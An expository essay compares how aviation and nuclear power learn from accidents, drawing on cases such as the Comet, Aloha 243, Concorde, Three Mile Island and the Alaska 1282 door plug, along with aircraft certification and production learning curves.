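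On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near the island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline suspended its Comet flights, and a committee considered possible causes, including vibrating control surfaces and metal fatigue in the wings, but thought fire the most likely. Engineers modified the aircraft, and the chairman of the Air Registration Board told the minister that the changes dealt with "every possibility that imagination has suggested". Flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people.

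The committee had found no reason to suspect the cabin, because de Havilland's test cabin had survived about 18,000 applications of pressure. Investigators now put a complete Comet in a water tank and pressurised its cabin repeatedly. They used water because a cabin full of compressed air would have burst with the force of a 500-pound bomb. The aircraft had already made 1,230 flights, and its cabin split at the corner of a window after the equivalent of 1,830 more.

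Meanwhile, the navy searched the seabed off Elba with underwater television cameras. Investigators released wooden models that broke apart in the air, to see how the pieces of the real aircraft would have fallen. They widened the search, and an Italian fishing boat brought up the part of the cabin roof where the break had begun.

The inquiry blamed the Comet crashes on high stress around windows and other openings, and found that details such as bolt holes raised that stress further. De Havilland had calculated an average stress of 28,000 pounds per square inch around the corners of the cabin windows, but the inquiry concluded that the stress at the edge was probably over 40,000. The Elba aircraft first split near a small roof window that covered a radio aerial, not at a passenger window. The crack had probably started at the edge of a bolt hole near the window's corner. Downer and many popular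 accounts attribute the crashes to the Comet's rectangular windows, and the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* puts more weight on the windows' squarish shape than the inquiry did.

Searchers recovered too little of the Naples aircraft to establish directly why it crashed. The Air Registration Board's chief technical officer agreed that the Elba cabin had burst, but was not entirely convinced that fatigue was the cause, because the cabin tested in the tank had lasted more than twice as long as either of the two that crashed. The court answered that the fatigue lives of nominally identical structures can differ by a factor of nine, and that the investigators had ruled out the alternatives.

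The first attempt to learn from the Comet failed because engineers fixed many things that had not caused the crash. The second led to a lasting change in British rules, which from 1956 required manufacturers to test a complete cabin for fatigue, using one that had not already been through strength tests.

De Havilland had designed the Comet for a safe life, a number of flights after which the airline would repair or replace critical parts. Boeing and other manufacturers of the period preferred fail-safe structures, which have alternative paths for the load and features meant to stop a crack from spreading, although one of those features failed in 1988.

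### From a corroded joint to a new requirement

On 28 April 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 was flying at 24,000 feet over Hawaii when about 18 feet (5.5 metres) of its cabin roof tore away. The rush of air swept a flight attendant out of the plane. The pilots landed on Maui, and the other 94 people aboard, including the pilots, survived, eight of them with serious injuries.

The skin had failed along a joint where one panel overlapped the next by about three inches. Boeing designed these joints in early 737s so that glue would carry the load from cabin pressure. The glue had to stay extremely cold until workers used it, and it sometimes bonded badly. Moisture then got in and corroded the metal, more of the glue came loose, and the load shifted to the rivets. The rivet holes had thin, sharp edges where fatigue cracks could easily begin.

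Airlines had reported trouble with the joint 18 years before the accident. The table, based mainly on the FAA's *Boeing 737-200*, traces the problem from the first reports to the requirements for new designs.

| Year | What people found | What Boeing or the FAA did |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Corrosion in the joints | Boeing advised airlines to seal them, which only partly worked |
| 1972 | Continuing problems with the glue | Boeing redesigned the joint for new aircraft and told airlines to inspect the old ones for corrosion |
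| 1974 | Loose straps that were supposed to stop cracks | Boeing added checks for fatigue cracks, although nobody had yet found any |
| 1987 | Fatigue cracks at four joints | Boeing recommended inspecting all the joints, but the FAA required inspection of only two |
| 1988 | The Aloha accident, at a joint outside the FAA's order | The FAA ordered further inspections and repairs |
| 1998 | | The FAA required full-scale fatigue tests showing that new designs would not develop widespread cracking within their intended life |
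| 2002 | | The FAA ordered airlines to replace parts of the old joints |
| 2010 | | The FAA required manufacturers to set a limit on how long their inspection programmes could keep an ageing structure safe |

Boeing's recommendations were service bulletins, which an airline may be free to ignore, but the FAA's 1987 order was an airworthiness directive, which legally requires every operator of an aircraft type to inspect or modify its planes. The agency limited the order to the two joints most likely to crack according to its statistics, partly because inspecting the others would have been so much work.

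The NTSB's *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711* gives the probable cause as the airline's failure to detect the damage. Aloha's flights averaged only 24 minutes, so its aircraft went through about twice as many pressure cycles per hour as Boeing had assumed, but the airline scheduled its main inspections by flight hours. After the accident, inspectors found bulging skin, popped rivets or flaking paint on almost every 737 in the airline's fleet. Boeing had already evaluated Aloha's maintenance and told the airline about its ageing aircraft, but the FAA's inspector did not have access to the findings.

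In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, Downer (2010) focuses on a mistaken belief about cracks. Engineers expected a crack to grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch it. If inspectors missed it, straps in the fuselage were supposed to turn the crack so that a small flap of skin would open and release the pressure safely. The design allowed for a crack up to 40 inches long. In the Aloha accident, many tiny cracks along a row of rivets suddenly joined into a much longer one. Downer calls this an epistemic accident, one caused by a reasonable belief that turns out to be false.

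Better maintenance could well have saved this aircraft, but the rules required so little of it because engineers wrongly believed that any dangerous damage to the thin fuselage skin would be obvious. A special inspection programme for older jets had left out the skin for that reason. Both tests and earlier experience with the fleet had seemed to support the engineers' belief.

Downer contrasts epistemic accidents with what the sociologist Charles Perrow called normal accidents, in which several trivial faults happen to combine. The same combination is unlikely to occur twice, so engineers learn little from it. An epistemic accident can recur on any aircraft with the same flaw, so investigating one can prevent many others.

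### Learning before an accident

Of the 306 accidents that Boeing counts in the modern jet fleet for 2016–2025, 275 killed nobody. In ten of the 36 accidents in 2025, the tail struck the runway during landing, and four of those ten involved the Airbus A321neo. Analysts would need to compare that with the model's share of landings before calling it a pattern, but with thousands of similar aircraft in service, they have the data to do so.

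Airlines also learn from flights on which nothing broke. On 1 December 1974, a TWA Boeing 727 approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood an instruction and descended too early, killing 92 people. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a similar instruction and narrowly missed the same high ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

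In 1976 the FAA and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System to pass on such warnings. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others send reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information. The FAA generally imposes no penalty for an unintentional violation reported within ten days, unless it involves a crime or an accident. NASA has received more than two million reports. Because reporting is voluntary, an increase in reports may mean only that people have become more willing to report, so the system is better at finding hazards than at measuring how common they are.

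Flight-data monitoring fills part of that gap. Recorders store hundreds of measurements throughout each flight, and software picks out events such as an unusually fast descent or a late touchdown. Analysts look for patterns across thousands of flights. If terrain warnings cluster on one approach, for example, the published route may pass too close to a hill. International standards have required such programmes for airlines' larger aircraft since 2005, though in the United States they are voluntary. Airlines usually agree with their pilots not to use the data to punish them.

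US government and industry groups formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) in the late 1990s to choose safety measures based on this kind of evidence. The team sorts accidents by type, estimates how much each possible measure would reduce risk, and asks its members to adopt the best ones. It aimed to cut the risk of death on US commercial flights by 80% in ten years, and reported that the risk had fallen by 83% by 2008.

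It is hard to establish how much of that was due to CAST. In Boeing's regional figures, the fatal accident rate of airlines from North and Central America and the Caribbean was 43% lower in 2006–2015 than in the decade before. The rate fell by 46% for airlines from Europe and the North Atlantic and by 71% for those from Asia and the Pacific. Airlines elsewhere adopted many of the same measures, and airlines in every region were buying newer aircraft, so no region can serve as a clean comparison.

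Collecting warnings is also easier than acting on them. After an airliner and a helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport in January 2025, the NTSB counted more than 15,000 occasions in about three years when airliners and helicopters had come close around the airport. In 85 of these, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA had the data, but helicopters were still using the route near the airport on the night of the accident.

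### Concorde

Concorde, which Downer treats as an exception among airliners, lacked both design stability and service experience. Only 14 entered service. After one crashed in July 2000, the French air accident investigation bureau called Concorde's service experience "particularly limited" and noted that some of its systems malfunctioned more often than those on other aircraft (BEA's *Concorde Recommendations* (2022)).

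Boeing counts 645 fatal accidents in 998 million departures by large jets from 1959 to 2025, or about 0.65 per million. Downer's figures for Concorde give a rate about thirty times as high, but his total of 50,000 flights is probably too low. According to British Airways' *Celebrating Concorde*, that airline's Concordes alone made just under 50,000 flights, and Air France also flew Concorde. If Air France made as many flights, the rate would be 10 per million.

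If Concorde had been as safe as the average jet, its chance of at least one fatal crash would have been about 3% in 50,000 flights and 6% in 100,000. The crash is therefore some evidence that Concorde was less safe, but it is weaker than it looks because people chose Concorde as an example after it had crashed. The day before the accident, its fatal accident rate was zero, which would have been equally poor evidence that it was unusually safe.

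A single crash proves that a particular failure can happen. In 2000, an Air France Concorde taking off from Paris ran over a strip of metal that had fallen from another airliner, and a tyre burst. A large piece of the tyre struck the wing, a fuel tank ruptured and the fuel caught fire. All 109 people on board died, as did four on the ground.

Concorde had far more tyre failures than crashes. French investigators counted 57 tyre bursts since 1976, and debris had damaged fuel tanks on at least six occasions before the fatal flight (Tyrepress, *Concorde “Had History Of Tyre Failures”*). That is roughly one burst for every 900 to 1,800 flights, an estimate based on far more than a single event. At Washington in June 1979, two tyres failed during takeoff and debris punctured a tank, but the aircraft landed safely 24 minutes later (BEA, *Incident to the Concorde registered F-BVFC operated by Air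 France*).

So even this tiny fleet had revealed the hazard within about three years of entering service. Engineers improved the tyres and wheels and added a warning for low tyre pressure, but they did not line the tanks until after the crash. Concorde supports Downer's view that a new design with little service experience is risky, but the weakest part of the process in this case was the response to a known hazard.

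### Fly-by-wire controls and composite airframes

Ordinary airliners have also changed a good deal, by adopting fly-by-wire controls and composite airframes. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. Composite airframes use carbon fibre set in plastic where earlier jets used aluminium. Downer doesn't count either change as a break with design stability, because manufacturers adopted them only after military aircraft had used both for decades. He acknowledges that many aviation engineers considered the move to composites radical, as Rebecca Slayton and Graham Spinardi found when they studied the Boeing 787.

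The Airbus A320 brought digital fly-by-wire to airline service in 1988, only about five years, not decades, after the F/A-18 became the first fighter to enter service with it. Engineers can also learn little from a fighter's record about how airline pilots will use the system. In January 1992 an A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. Investigators thought the pilots had probably selected a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. The cockpit display showed the two settings in a similar way, and Airbus later changed it.

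Airbus' figures show that fly-by-wire jets have had far fewer loss-of-control accidents than the generation before them. A large design change can therefore improve safety, at least when a big fleet quickly exposes the mistakes in the new design.

Manufacturers introduced composites in smaller steps. Airbus used them for the tail fin of the A310 in the 1980s, and Boeing for the tail of the 777 in the 1990s, before the 787 entered service in 2011 with a composite fuselage and wings. By spring 2025 the 787 fleet had flown more than 30 million hours with no known fatal structural failure. By the rule of three, this shows that such failures happen less than about once in ten million hours. But the oldest 787s are still younger than the Aloha aircraft was when its roof came off, and some kinds of damage may take longer to appear.

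The 787's most serious early problem was its lithium-ion batteries. Boeing had calculated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in ten million flight hours. Two batteries overheated in January 2013, when the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. Nobody died, and regulators grounded the aircraft until Boeing had redesigned the battery and put it in a steel box that vents outside. Boeing's estimate for this new component was too low by a factor of at least a hundred, much as Downer would expect, and the error came to light within about 15 months of service.

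Lessons from failures in one material can also apply to another. *Demonstrating damage tolerance of composite airframes*, a paper in NASA's archive, uses the Aloha accident to justify the principle that a structure must stay safe with damage that inspectors have not yet found. A designer working in carbon fibre can use that principle, even though the details of cracks between rivets in aluminium may be no help.

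### How nuclear operators learn from one another

As with TWA, a warning from an earlier incident failed to reach nuclear operators. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was at low power, and they recognised the problem in time. An engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, urged the company to send its customers clearer instructions, but it still had not sent them by March 1979, when operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake in another Babcock & Wilcox reactor.

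Much of the sequence of events at Three Mile Island had already happened once, so engineers could have learned from the earlier occurrence. Perrow, however, considered Three Mile Island a normal accident, and Downer agrees.

US plants must now notify the NRC of serious events within hours and send a written report within 60 days. The NRC can circulate a notice, demand a response from every owner, or issue a binding order, the closest nuclear equivalent of an airworthiness directive. An airline can usually tell from a directive whether it applies to a particular aircraft, but nuclear owners often have to investigate first because their plants differ.

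In December 1979, US nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It analyses events at each plant, warns the others, accredits training and sends experienced staff from other companies to inspect each plant about every two years. INPO rates the plants, company chiefs see one another's results, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the ratings when setting premiums. The companies have a strong reason to care about one another's performance, because a serious accident at one plant could lead the government to shut others.

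Before Chernobyl, operators in the Soviet bloc and the West had little direct contact. In 1989 they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which now covers almost all the world's power reactors. Its members review one another's plants and exchange event reports. Both organisations keep plant reviews confidential, which encourages frankness but prevents outsiders from judging the reviews as they can judge a published air accident report.

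The response to cracked nozzles in reactor lids shows this system both succeeding and failing. In 1991 workers at the Bugey plant in France found a leak where a control-rod nozzle passed through the reactor vessel's lid. American owners studied their own plants but thought dangerous cracking was unlikely. In early 2001 inspectors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found a more dangerous kind of crack, and that August the NRC asked owners of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect the nozzles by the end of the year.

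Davis-Besse's owner got permission to wait until February 2002. Workers then found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole through the lid's steel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold in the reactor's coolant. Staff had seen acid deposits and rust for years, much as mechanics at Aloha had come to accept corrosion. The NRC ordered regular inspections in 2003, and many owners have since installed new lids with nozzles made of a more resistant alloy.

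### Flight hours and reactor hours

The world's power reactors have accumulated about 21,000 reactor-years, or 184 million hours. Large jets had flown 1,969 million hours by the end of 2025, about eleven times as many. The gap is much smaller than the number of aircraft might suggest because reactors usually run day and night.

The reactor figures below count calendar time, including shutdowns, so they somewhat overstate operating experience.

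| Fleet | Approximate hours |
|---|---|
| All large jets since 1959 | 1,969 million |
| All power reactors | 184 million |
| Average for each of the 44 jet types in Boeing's tables | 45 million |
| Boeing 787, to spring 2025 | More than 30 million |
| France's 900-megawatt reactors, one of the largest families of similar plants | 13 million |
| Westinghouse AP1000 | 0.35 million |

The 787 has more than twice the operating experience of the French reactor family, although the first of those reactors started more than thirty years before the first 787 carried passengers. A fleet of 1,000 average jets would take about 50 days to match the total operating experience of the AP1000 reactors.

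Comparing operating hours also misses part of the difference, because many failures occur when a machine starts, stops or changes state. In Boeing's analysis, landing takes about 1% of flight time but accounts for 35% of fatal accidents, and pressure cycles did more than flying hours to crack Aloha's fuselage. Jets have made almost a billion flights, while a reactor may run for more than a year between shutdowns, so reactor operators see far fewer of these changes. They partly compensate by regularly testing standby pumps, valves and generators.

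### Did nuclear operation improve?

In the early 1980s a typical US reactor had several unplanned automatic shutdowns a year. Since the late 1990s the average has been below one. US reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and around 90% since the early 2000s. Both trends are good signs of better maintenance and operation, and fewer unplanned shutdowns mean fewer occasions when safety equipment has to work, but neither trend directly measures the chance of a meltdown.

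The NRC comes closer to measuring that with accident precursors, events that would have led to core damage if certain other things had also gone wrong. Analysts estimate how likely those other failures were. In the most serious class, the chance of core damage was at least one in a thousand. Most of these events happened in the 1970s and 1980s, and the latest was the corroded lid at Davis-Besse in 2002. Precursors are more common than meltdowns, so they show a trend sooner. But analysts calculate their severity with the same kind of risk model that may have missed a hazard before.

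The steep fall in common-cause failures at US plants also suggests that problems became rarer. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* finds that costly nuclear events per reactor have become less frequent worldwide since the 1970s, with a marked drop after Chernobyl. It also finds that the typical event became less costly after Three Mile Island, while the worst events came to dominate the total cost. This is what one would expect if operators had learned to prevent frequent failures much better than rare ones.

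Downer accepts that the nuclear industry learns, but argues that its lessons are fewer and less useful than aviation's because there are few reactors and their designs vary. Operators may learn not to put every backup generator underground, but they rarely get the detailed knowledge that comes from thousands of copies of one machine. The figures for hours per design support him. Yet the cracks at Bugey were relevant to American reactors from other manufacturers, and better training and maintenance helped plants of every kind. Differences in design reduce what operators can learn from one another, but by less than his argument implies.

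A shortage of experience was not the only cause of the worst accidents, since each followed a warning event at another plant. Before Three Mile Island, there was the event at Davis-Besse. In 1983, tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania showed that inserting the control rods in a reactor of Chernobyl's type could briefly increase its power, and the designers had not corrected this by the time of the Chernobyl accident in 1986. In December 1999, a storm flooded part of the Blayais plant in France and disabled some of its safety pumps. French plants strengthened their flood defences, but TEPCO was still studying its own tsunami estimate when a tsunami struck Fukushima in 2011.

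Engineers had identified all three of these weaknesses before the accidents, and quicker action could have prevented or limited the damage. However, the important warning is easier to recognise after an accident than among thousands of minor reports beforehand. Downer's objection is strongest for flaws nobody has encountered yet. If the AP1000 has a flaw that leads to an accident every 1,000 reactor-years on average, the six reactors now running would probably operate for more than a century before the first such accident.

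## How thousands of identical aircraft are built

Airlines can apply the same correction across a fleet because regulators and manufacturers keep its aircraft alike through three approvals, which cover the design, the factory and each finished aircraft.

### Three approvals

A type certificate is a regulator's approval of a design, and it covers every aircraft built to that design. According to the FAA's *How it Works* (2026), the applicant first describes the aircraft, and the agency decides which rules it must meet, adding special conditions for features the existing rules don't cover. Before the main testing starts, the two sides agree on how the applicant will show that the aircraft meets each rule. The FAA says certifying a new type can take five to nine years.

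To make sure the five-hundredth aircraft matches the ones tested, the company needs a separate production certificate, which approves its system for building aircraft that conform to the design. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Quality system* requires the company to describe in writing how it ensures that workers use only current, approved drawings and that suppliers deliver what it ordered. FAA inspectors may examine the factory, its data and any aircraft in it, and may watch tests at a supplier's plant.

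A company can also build aircraft with only a type certificate, but the FAA then has to inspect every one. The FAA's *Production Certificates* warns of delays and says the agency will normally stop these inspections six months after it issues the type certificate.

The last approval is the airworthiness certificate, which covers a single aircraft. Under the US regulations in the eCFR's *Airworthiness Certificates*, a new aircraft from an approved factory is entitled to this certificate "without further showing", although the FAA may still inspect the aircraft. The certificate passes to the next owner with the aircraft. It stays valid while the aircraft remains on the US register and its maintenance and any alterations follow the rules.

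| Approval | Who applies | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | The designer | The design meets the safety rules | Whether any later aircraft matches the design |
| Production certificate | The manufacturer | The factory has a system for building matching aircraft | Whether workers followed the system on a given day |
| Airworthiness certificate | The aircraft's owner | This aircraft matches the design and is fit to fly | Its condition after years of use |

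This arrangement makes mass production possible. The manufacturer does not have to test another wing to destruction or redraw the fault trees for aircraft number 5,000, because the evidence for the design applies to that aircraft too, but only if it matches the design.

### Who inspects the aircraft

The FAA's certification service has just over 1,300 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other specialists, who oversee nearly all US civil aircraft, engines and propellers. They could not check every part of every aircraft, so the agency delegates much of the work. At Boeing, a unit of company employees represents the FAA. Its members can inspect a finished aircraft and sign its airworthiness certificate.

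The FAA says it has never let companies certify themselves, and that US aviation has relied on delegation since the 1920s. The weakness is that the employees given this authority judge the work of the company that pays them. Since 2022 the FAA has required manufacturers to investigate every allegation that managers interfered with these employees, and to report the results.

The FAA can also take back the job of issuing airworthiness certificates, as it did from Boeing for the 737 MAX in 2019, after the two crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production faults. Some 787s had gaps between fuselage sections that were a few thousandths of an inch wider than the design allowed.

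From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for the two models in alternating weeks. The FAA (2026) reported that over eight months its findings on production quality were comparable whichever of them issued the certificates. It returned the job to Boeing on 20 July 2026. This was a fairly good test because the same factories built the aircraft in both sets of weeks. The result suggests that Boeing's inspectors were about as strict as the government's, but the test could not reveal a fault that both would miss.

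### Changing a certified design

Manufacturers often change their aircraft, and each change could undermine the evidence behind the type certificate. The eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates* divides changes into minor and major. A minor change has no appreciable effect on weight, strength, reliability or anything else that matters to airworthiness, and a manufacturer may approve it by a method the FAA has accepted, before sending the agency any data. Every other change is major, and the manufacturer has to submit data and show that both the change and the areas it affects meet the rules.

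Deciding which year's rules apply is harder. In principle, a changed aircraft must meet the requirements in force when the manufacturer applies for approval of the change. But the manufacturer may use older requirements if the FAA finds that the change is not significant, that it does not affect the area in question, or that meeting the newer ones would be impractical or add little safety. A change is automatically significant if the aircraft no longer has the same general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. If a change is extensive enough, the manufacturer must apply for a new type certificate.

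The FAA tightened these rules in *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000), which explained that manufacturers were producing fewer completely new designs and more old ones with many changes. The best-known case is the 737, which entered service in 1968. The FAA approved the 737 MAX almost half a century later by amending the existing certificate, a process that took about five years.

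Downer values this design stability, but the rules that favour it also give manufacturers a motive to describe a change as smaller than it is. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, he observes that regulators can demand more scrutiny of a new design than of a "light modification" but can never perfectly define what counts as one. He concludes that safety depends partly on the judgement of the people who run the company.

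### One design in many countries

An airliner built in France may belong to an Irish leasing company and fly for an airline in Colombia. Countries manage this through Annex 8 to the Chicago Convention, which sets binding minimum airworthiness standards. National rules add to these standards.

Annex 8 gives a central role to the state of design, the country whose authority oversees the company responsible for the aircraft type. The state of design issues the first type certificate. The United States does this for Boeing, and EASA does it for Airbus on behalf of European governments. According to the World Nuclear Association, countries where airlines register the aircraft then issue their own type certificates, but agreements between authorities mean they don't have to repeat the whole examination.

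In this process, called validation, the second authority usually concentrates on new technology and on differences between the two authorities' rules. For an imported aircraft, the FAA relies on the exporting country to certify that the aircraft matches the design and is safe to fly, then makes its own finding. Validation depends on trust, but an authority can always look more closely. European regulators reviewed the 737 MAX themselves before letting it return to service, which they did about two months after the FAA.

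The designer's duties last as long as aircraft of the type are flying. Airlines report faults to the designer as well as to their own authorities. If an airworthiness directive requires a design change, US rules oblige the type certificate holder to submit it when the FAA asks and to give the approved instructions to every operator. The state of design sends the safety information to the other countries where the aircraft are registered, and they adopt it or make their own assessment. An airline in Colombia therefore gets the same correction as one in France, usually within hours if it is urgent.

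The nuclear industry's CORDEL group admires this part of the system most. It wants reactor designers to have more responsibility for their plants for as long as the plants operate, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear plant design needs blue sky approach*.

### Why the production runs are so long

The A320 family overtook the 737 as the most-delivered jetliner in October 2025, when each had reached about 12,260 deliveries. Boeing had taken almost 58 years to deliver that many, and Airbus 37. In 2025 Airbus delivered 607 aircraft of the A320 family, and Boeing delivered 447 of the 737. Each of these totals is larger than the number of power reactors operating in the world.

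Certificates allow production on this scale, but manufacturers also need enough orders to sustain it. Developing a new airliner costs well over ten billion dollars, and a company can recover that only by selling many copies. Boeing and Airbus make nearly all large jets, so the world's orders go to a handful of designs.

Airlines also want standard aircraft. An airline that flies one family of aircraft can put any of its pilots on any of its planes, keep one stock of spare parts and train its mechanics once. Southwest flies about 800 aircraft, all of them 737s. Leasing companies own roughly half of the world's airliners and expect to lease each one to several airlines in turn, so they avoid unusual features that the next customer may not want.

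Aircraft can also fly to their customers, so the factory can stay in one place and keep the same tools, suppliers and much of the same workforce. Once in service, they operate in much the same conditions everywhere. The air at cruising altitude is thin and cold over every continent, runways follow international standards, and airports supply nearly the same fuel. Designers can therefore certify an aircraft for one range of temperatures, altitudes and loads, without changing the design to suit the ground at each airport.

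### Wright's learning curve

Long runs make each aircraft cheaper. In 1936 T. P. Wright, an engineer at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published the first well-known measurement of this effect. He found that each time a factory doubled the total number of aircraft it had built, the average labour cost per aircraft fell by about 20%. In symbols, if the first aircraft takes *C*₁ hours of work, the average for the first *n* aircraft is:

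Average hours = *C*₁ × *n*^(−*b*)

For a 20% fall at each doubling, 2^(−*b*) = 0.8, so *b* ≈ 0.32.

Suppose the first aircraft takes 100,000 hours. The average for the first two is 80,000, so the pair takes 160,000 and the second alone takes 60,000.

| Aircraft built so far | Average hours per aircraft | Hours for the latest aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 80,000 | 60,000 |
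| 4 | 64,000 | 45,400 |
| 8 | 51,200 | 35,500 |
| 64 | 26,200 | 17,800 |
| 1,024 | 10,700 | 7,300 |

Workers get faster with practice, managers remove delays, and engineers design tools that would not pay for themselves on a short production run. Material costs fall more slowly than labour costs, so the price of a whole aircraft falls by less than the table suggests.

Each doubling of total output takes more aircraft than the last. A factory that stops after eight aircraft has doubled its output three times, and its average cost per aircraft is still about half the cost of the first. Getting the average down to about a tenth takes ten doublings, or more than a thousand aircraft.

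Manufacturers plan for this by selling the first aircraft at a loss. By early 2016 Boeing had delivered almost 400 of its 787s. Its accounts showed that together they had cost more than $28 billion above what they would have at the average cost per aircraft it expected over the whole programme. Boeing could recover this excess, roughly $70 million an aircraft, only by building many more.

Costs can also rise again when a manufacturer loses experience. The economist Lanier Benkard studied Lockheed's L-1011, a three-engine jet of which the company sold only 250. He estimated in 2000 that Lockheed lost more than a third of its accumulated production experience each year as workers left or moved to other jobs, so costs rose when output fell. Steady orders therefore matter as well as a large total.

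### How identical are they?

Two aircraft of the same family are rarely identical. Airlines choose cabin layouts, radios and sometimes engines, and manufacturers revise details throughout a production run. EASA's *Notification of a Proposal to issue an Airworthiness Directive* (2026), a draft directive on one computer used in the A320 family, lists 41 models. They differ mainly in length, engines and structural details, and all fall under one type certificate.

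Aircraft of the same model become less alike in service. An airline patches a dent, adds a satellite antenna or replaces a pump with one from another approved supplier. Two aircraft built in the same week may also age at different rates. Aloha's 737s, for example, aged faster because of their short island flights. Owners must keep records of repairs and modifications so that mechanics know which instructions apply to each aircraft.

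Calling the aircraft "identical" therefore means that engineers know how they differ and have approved the differences. The danger comes from differences that nobody has recorded. The industry calls a defect that leaves the factory unnoticed an "escape".

### Four missing bolts

On 5 January 2024, a door-sized panel came off the left side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9, a 737 MAX model, at 14,830 feet as it climbed out of Portland, Oregon. Nobody was sitting in the seats next to the hole. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries, and the pilots landed safely.

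The panel was there because airlines can order the 737-9 with different numbers of seats. Planes with many seats need an extra emergency exit on each side. On other 737-9s, a panel called a plug fills the same opening. Cabin pressure pushes the plug outward against stops on the frame, and four bolts keep it from sliding up and over the stops.

Investigators found that all four bolts were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft, about three months before the accident. The NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) dates the mistake to September 2023. Workers at the factory in Renton, Washington, opened the plug on the 18th so that others could redo faulty rivets beside it, and somebody closed it the next day. None of the specialists who normally did this job was on duty then.

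Boeing required workers to create a record when they disturbed a part that inspectors had already accepted. The record would have listed the parts to put back and triggered a new inspection. Nobody created one, so nobody inspected the plug. The Washington Examiner's *NTSB finds systemic failures with FAA, Boeing* (2025) reports that the plug crept upward over the next 154 flights, by amounts too small for a pilot to notice in a routine check. According to Michigan Public (2025), investigators said even one of the four bolts could have held it.

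The full report, the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), blames Boeing's training, guidance and oversight of its workers rather than one careless person. Workers had struggled to follow the procedure for at least ten years, partly because it was long and unclear. Boeing had tried several corrections, which the FAA accepted, but they did not work. The board also criticised how Boeing had handled a decline in its workers' experience, the same loss that raised Lockheed's costs. It found that the FAA's audits and records were too poor for inspectors to see that the same problem kept returning.

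The type certificate did not protect this aircraft, because its safety analysis assumed that four bolts were in place and this aircraft had none. The FAA had taken over from Boeing the issuing of all 737 MAX airworthiness certificates in 2019, and it issued this aircraft's certificate itself, but the cabin wall covers the plug by the time of a final inspection. Because the record was missing, the only check likely to find the mistake was never done.

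Downer found the accident unusually worrying because the failure was so ordinary. Securing bolts, he writes, is "about the lowest-hanging fruit of high-reliability engineering". He sees the failure as a sign that Boeing's culture has declined, but warns against drawing large conclusions from small samples. The NTSB's findings support his view of the culture, though a procedure that had caused trouble for a decade suggests a long-standing weakness more than a sudden change.

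The FAA grounded 171 similar aircraft the next day, and airlines found loose bolts on some of them. The FAA approved a detailed inspection on 24 January, and most of the aircraft were flying again by early February. It also limited Boeing to 38 new 737s a month until October 2025, when it raised the limit to 42. The FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024), a rule that Congress ordered after the 737 MAX crashes, gives large manufacturers until May 2027 to set up a formal system for finding hazards before they cause accidents. Boeing already had a voluntary system, but it had not identified this risk.

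Boeing has also redesigned the plug to ensure that workers close it completely. In *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282*, the NTSB asks the FAA to require the new design on every aircraft with such a plug once the agency has certified it. A mistake on one aircraft would then lead to a change across the whole fleet.

### The same flaw in every aircraft

A manufacturing defect that inspection misses affects one aircraft or a few, but a flaw in the design is present in every copy. More accurate manufacturing does not remove a design flaw, because it reproduces the whole design more closely, including the flaw.

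The 787 battery grounding of January 2013 covered all 50 aircraft in service, nearly half of them operated by Japanese airlines. The FAA approved Boeing's new battery installation on 19 April, and passenger flights resumed about a week later, more than three months after the grounding began. Most of the delay came from designing and testing a solution. Installing it took about five days per aircraft, and Boeing sent teams around the world to do the work. Investigators traced the fires to short circuits inside battery cells but never established for certain what caused the short circuits, so the new installation included a steel box meant to make any future battery fire harmless.

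The A320 recall of November 2025 involved 120 times as many aircraft. On 30 October a JetBlue A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Cancún to Newark when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. The BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025* records that the drop lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot recovered. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 22 people had minor injuries, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*.

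Airbus suspected an elevator and aileron computer, which moves some of the control surfaces. Daniels (2026) explains in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* that the company found a recent version of the computer's software vulnerable to single-event upsets, in which a particle of radiation strikes a chip and changes a stored value. EASA calls the computer's malfunction only a possible contributing factor in the JetBlue incident, but judged that in the worst case the fault could move the elevators far enough to overload the aircraft's structure.

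Airbus alerted airlines on 28 November, and EASA issued an emergency airworthiness directive the same day. Airlines had to replace the software or the computer before an aircraft's next flight, though they could fly it up to three times without passengers to reach a workshop. About 3,000 A320-family jets were in the air when the alert went out to more than 350 operators, according to Reuters' *Airbus issues major A320 recall, threatening global flight disruption* (2025). The recall potentially covered 6,000 aircraft, more than half of the A320 family and about a fifth of the world's large jets.

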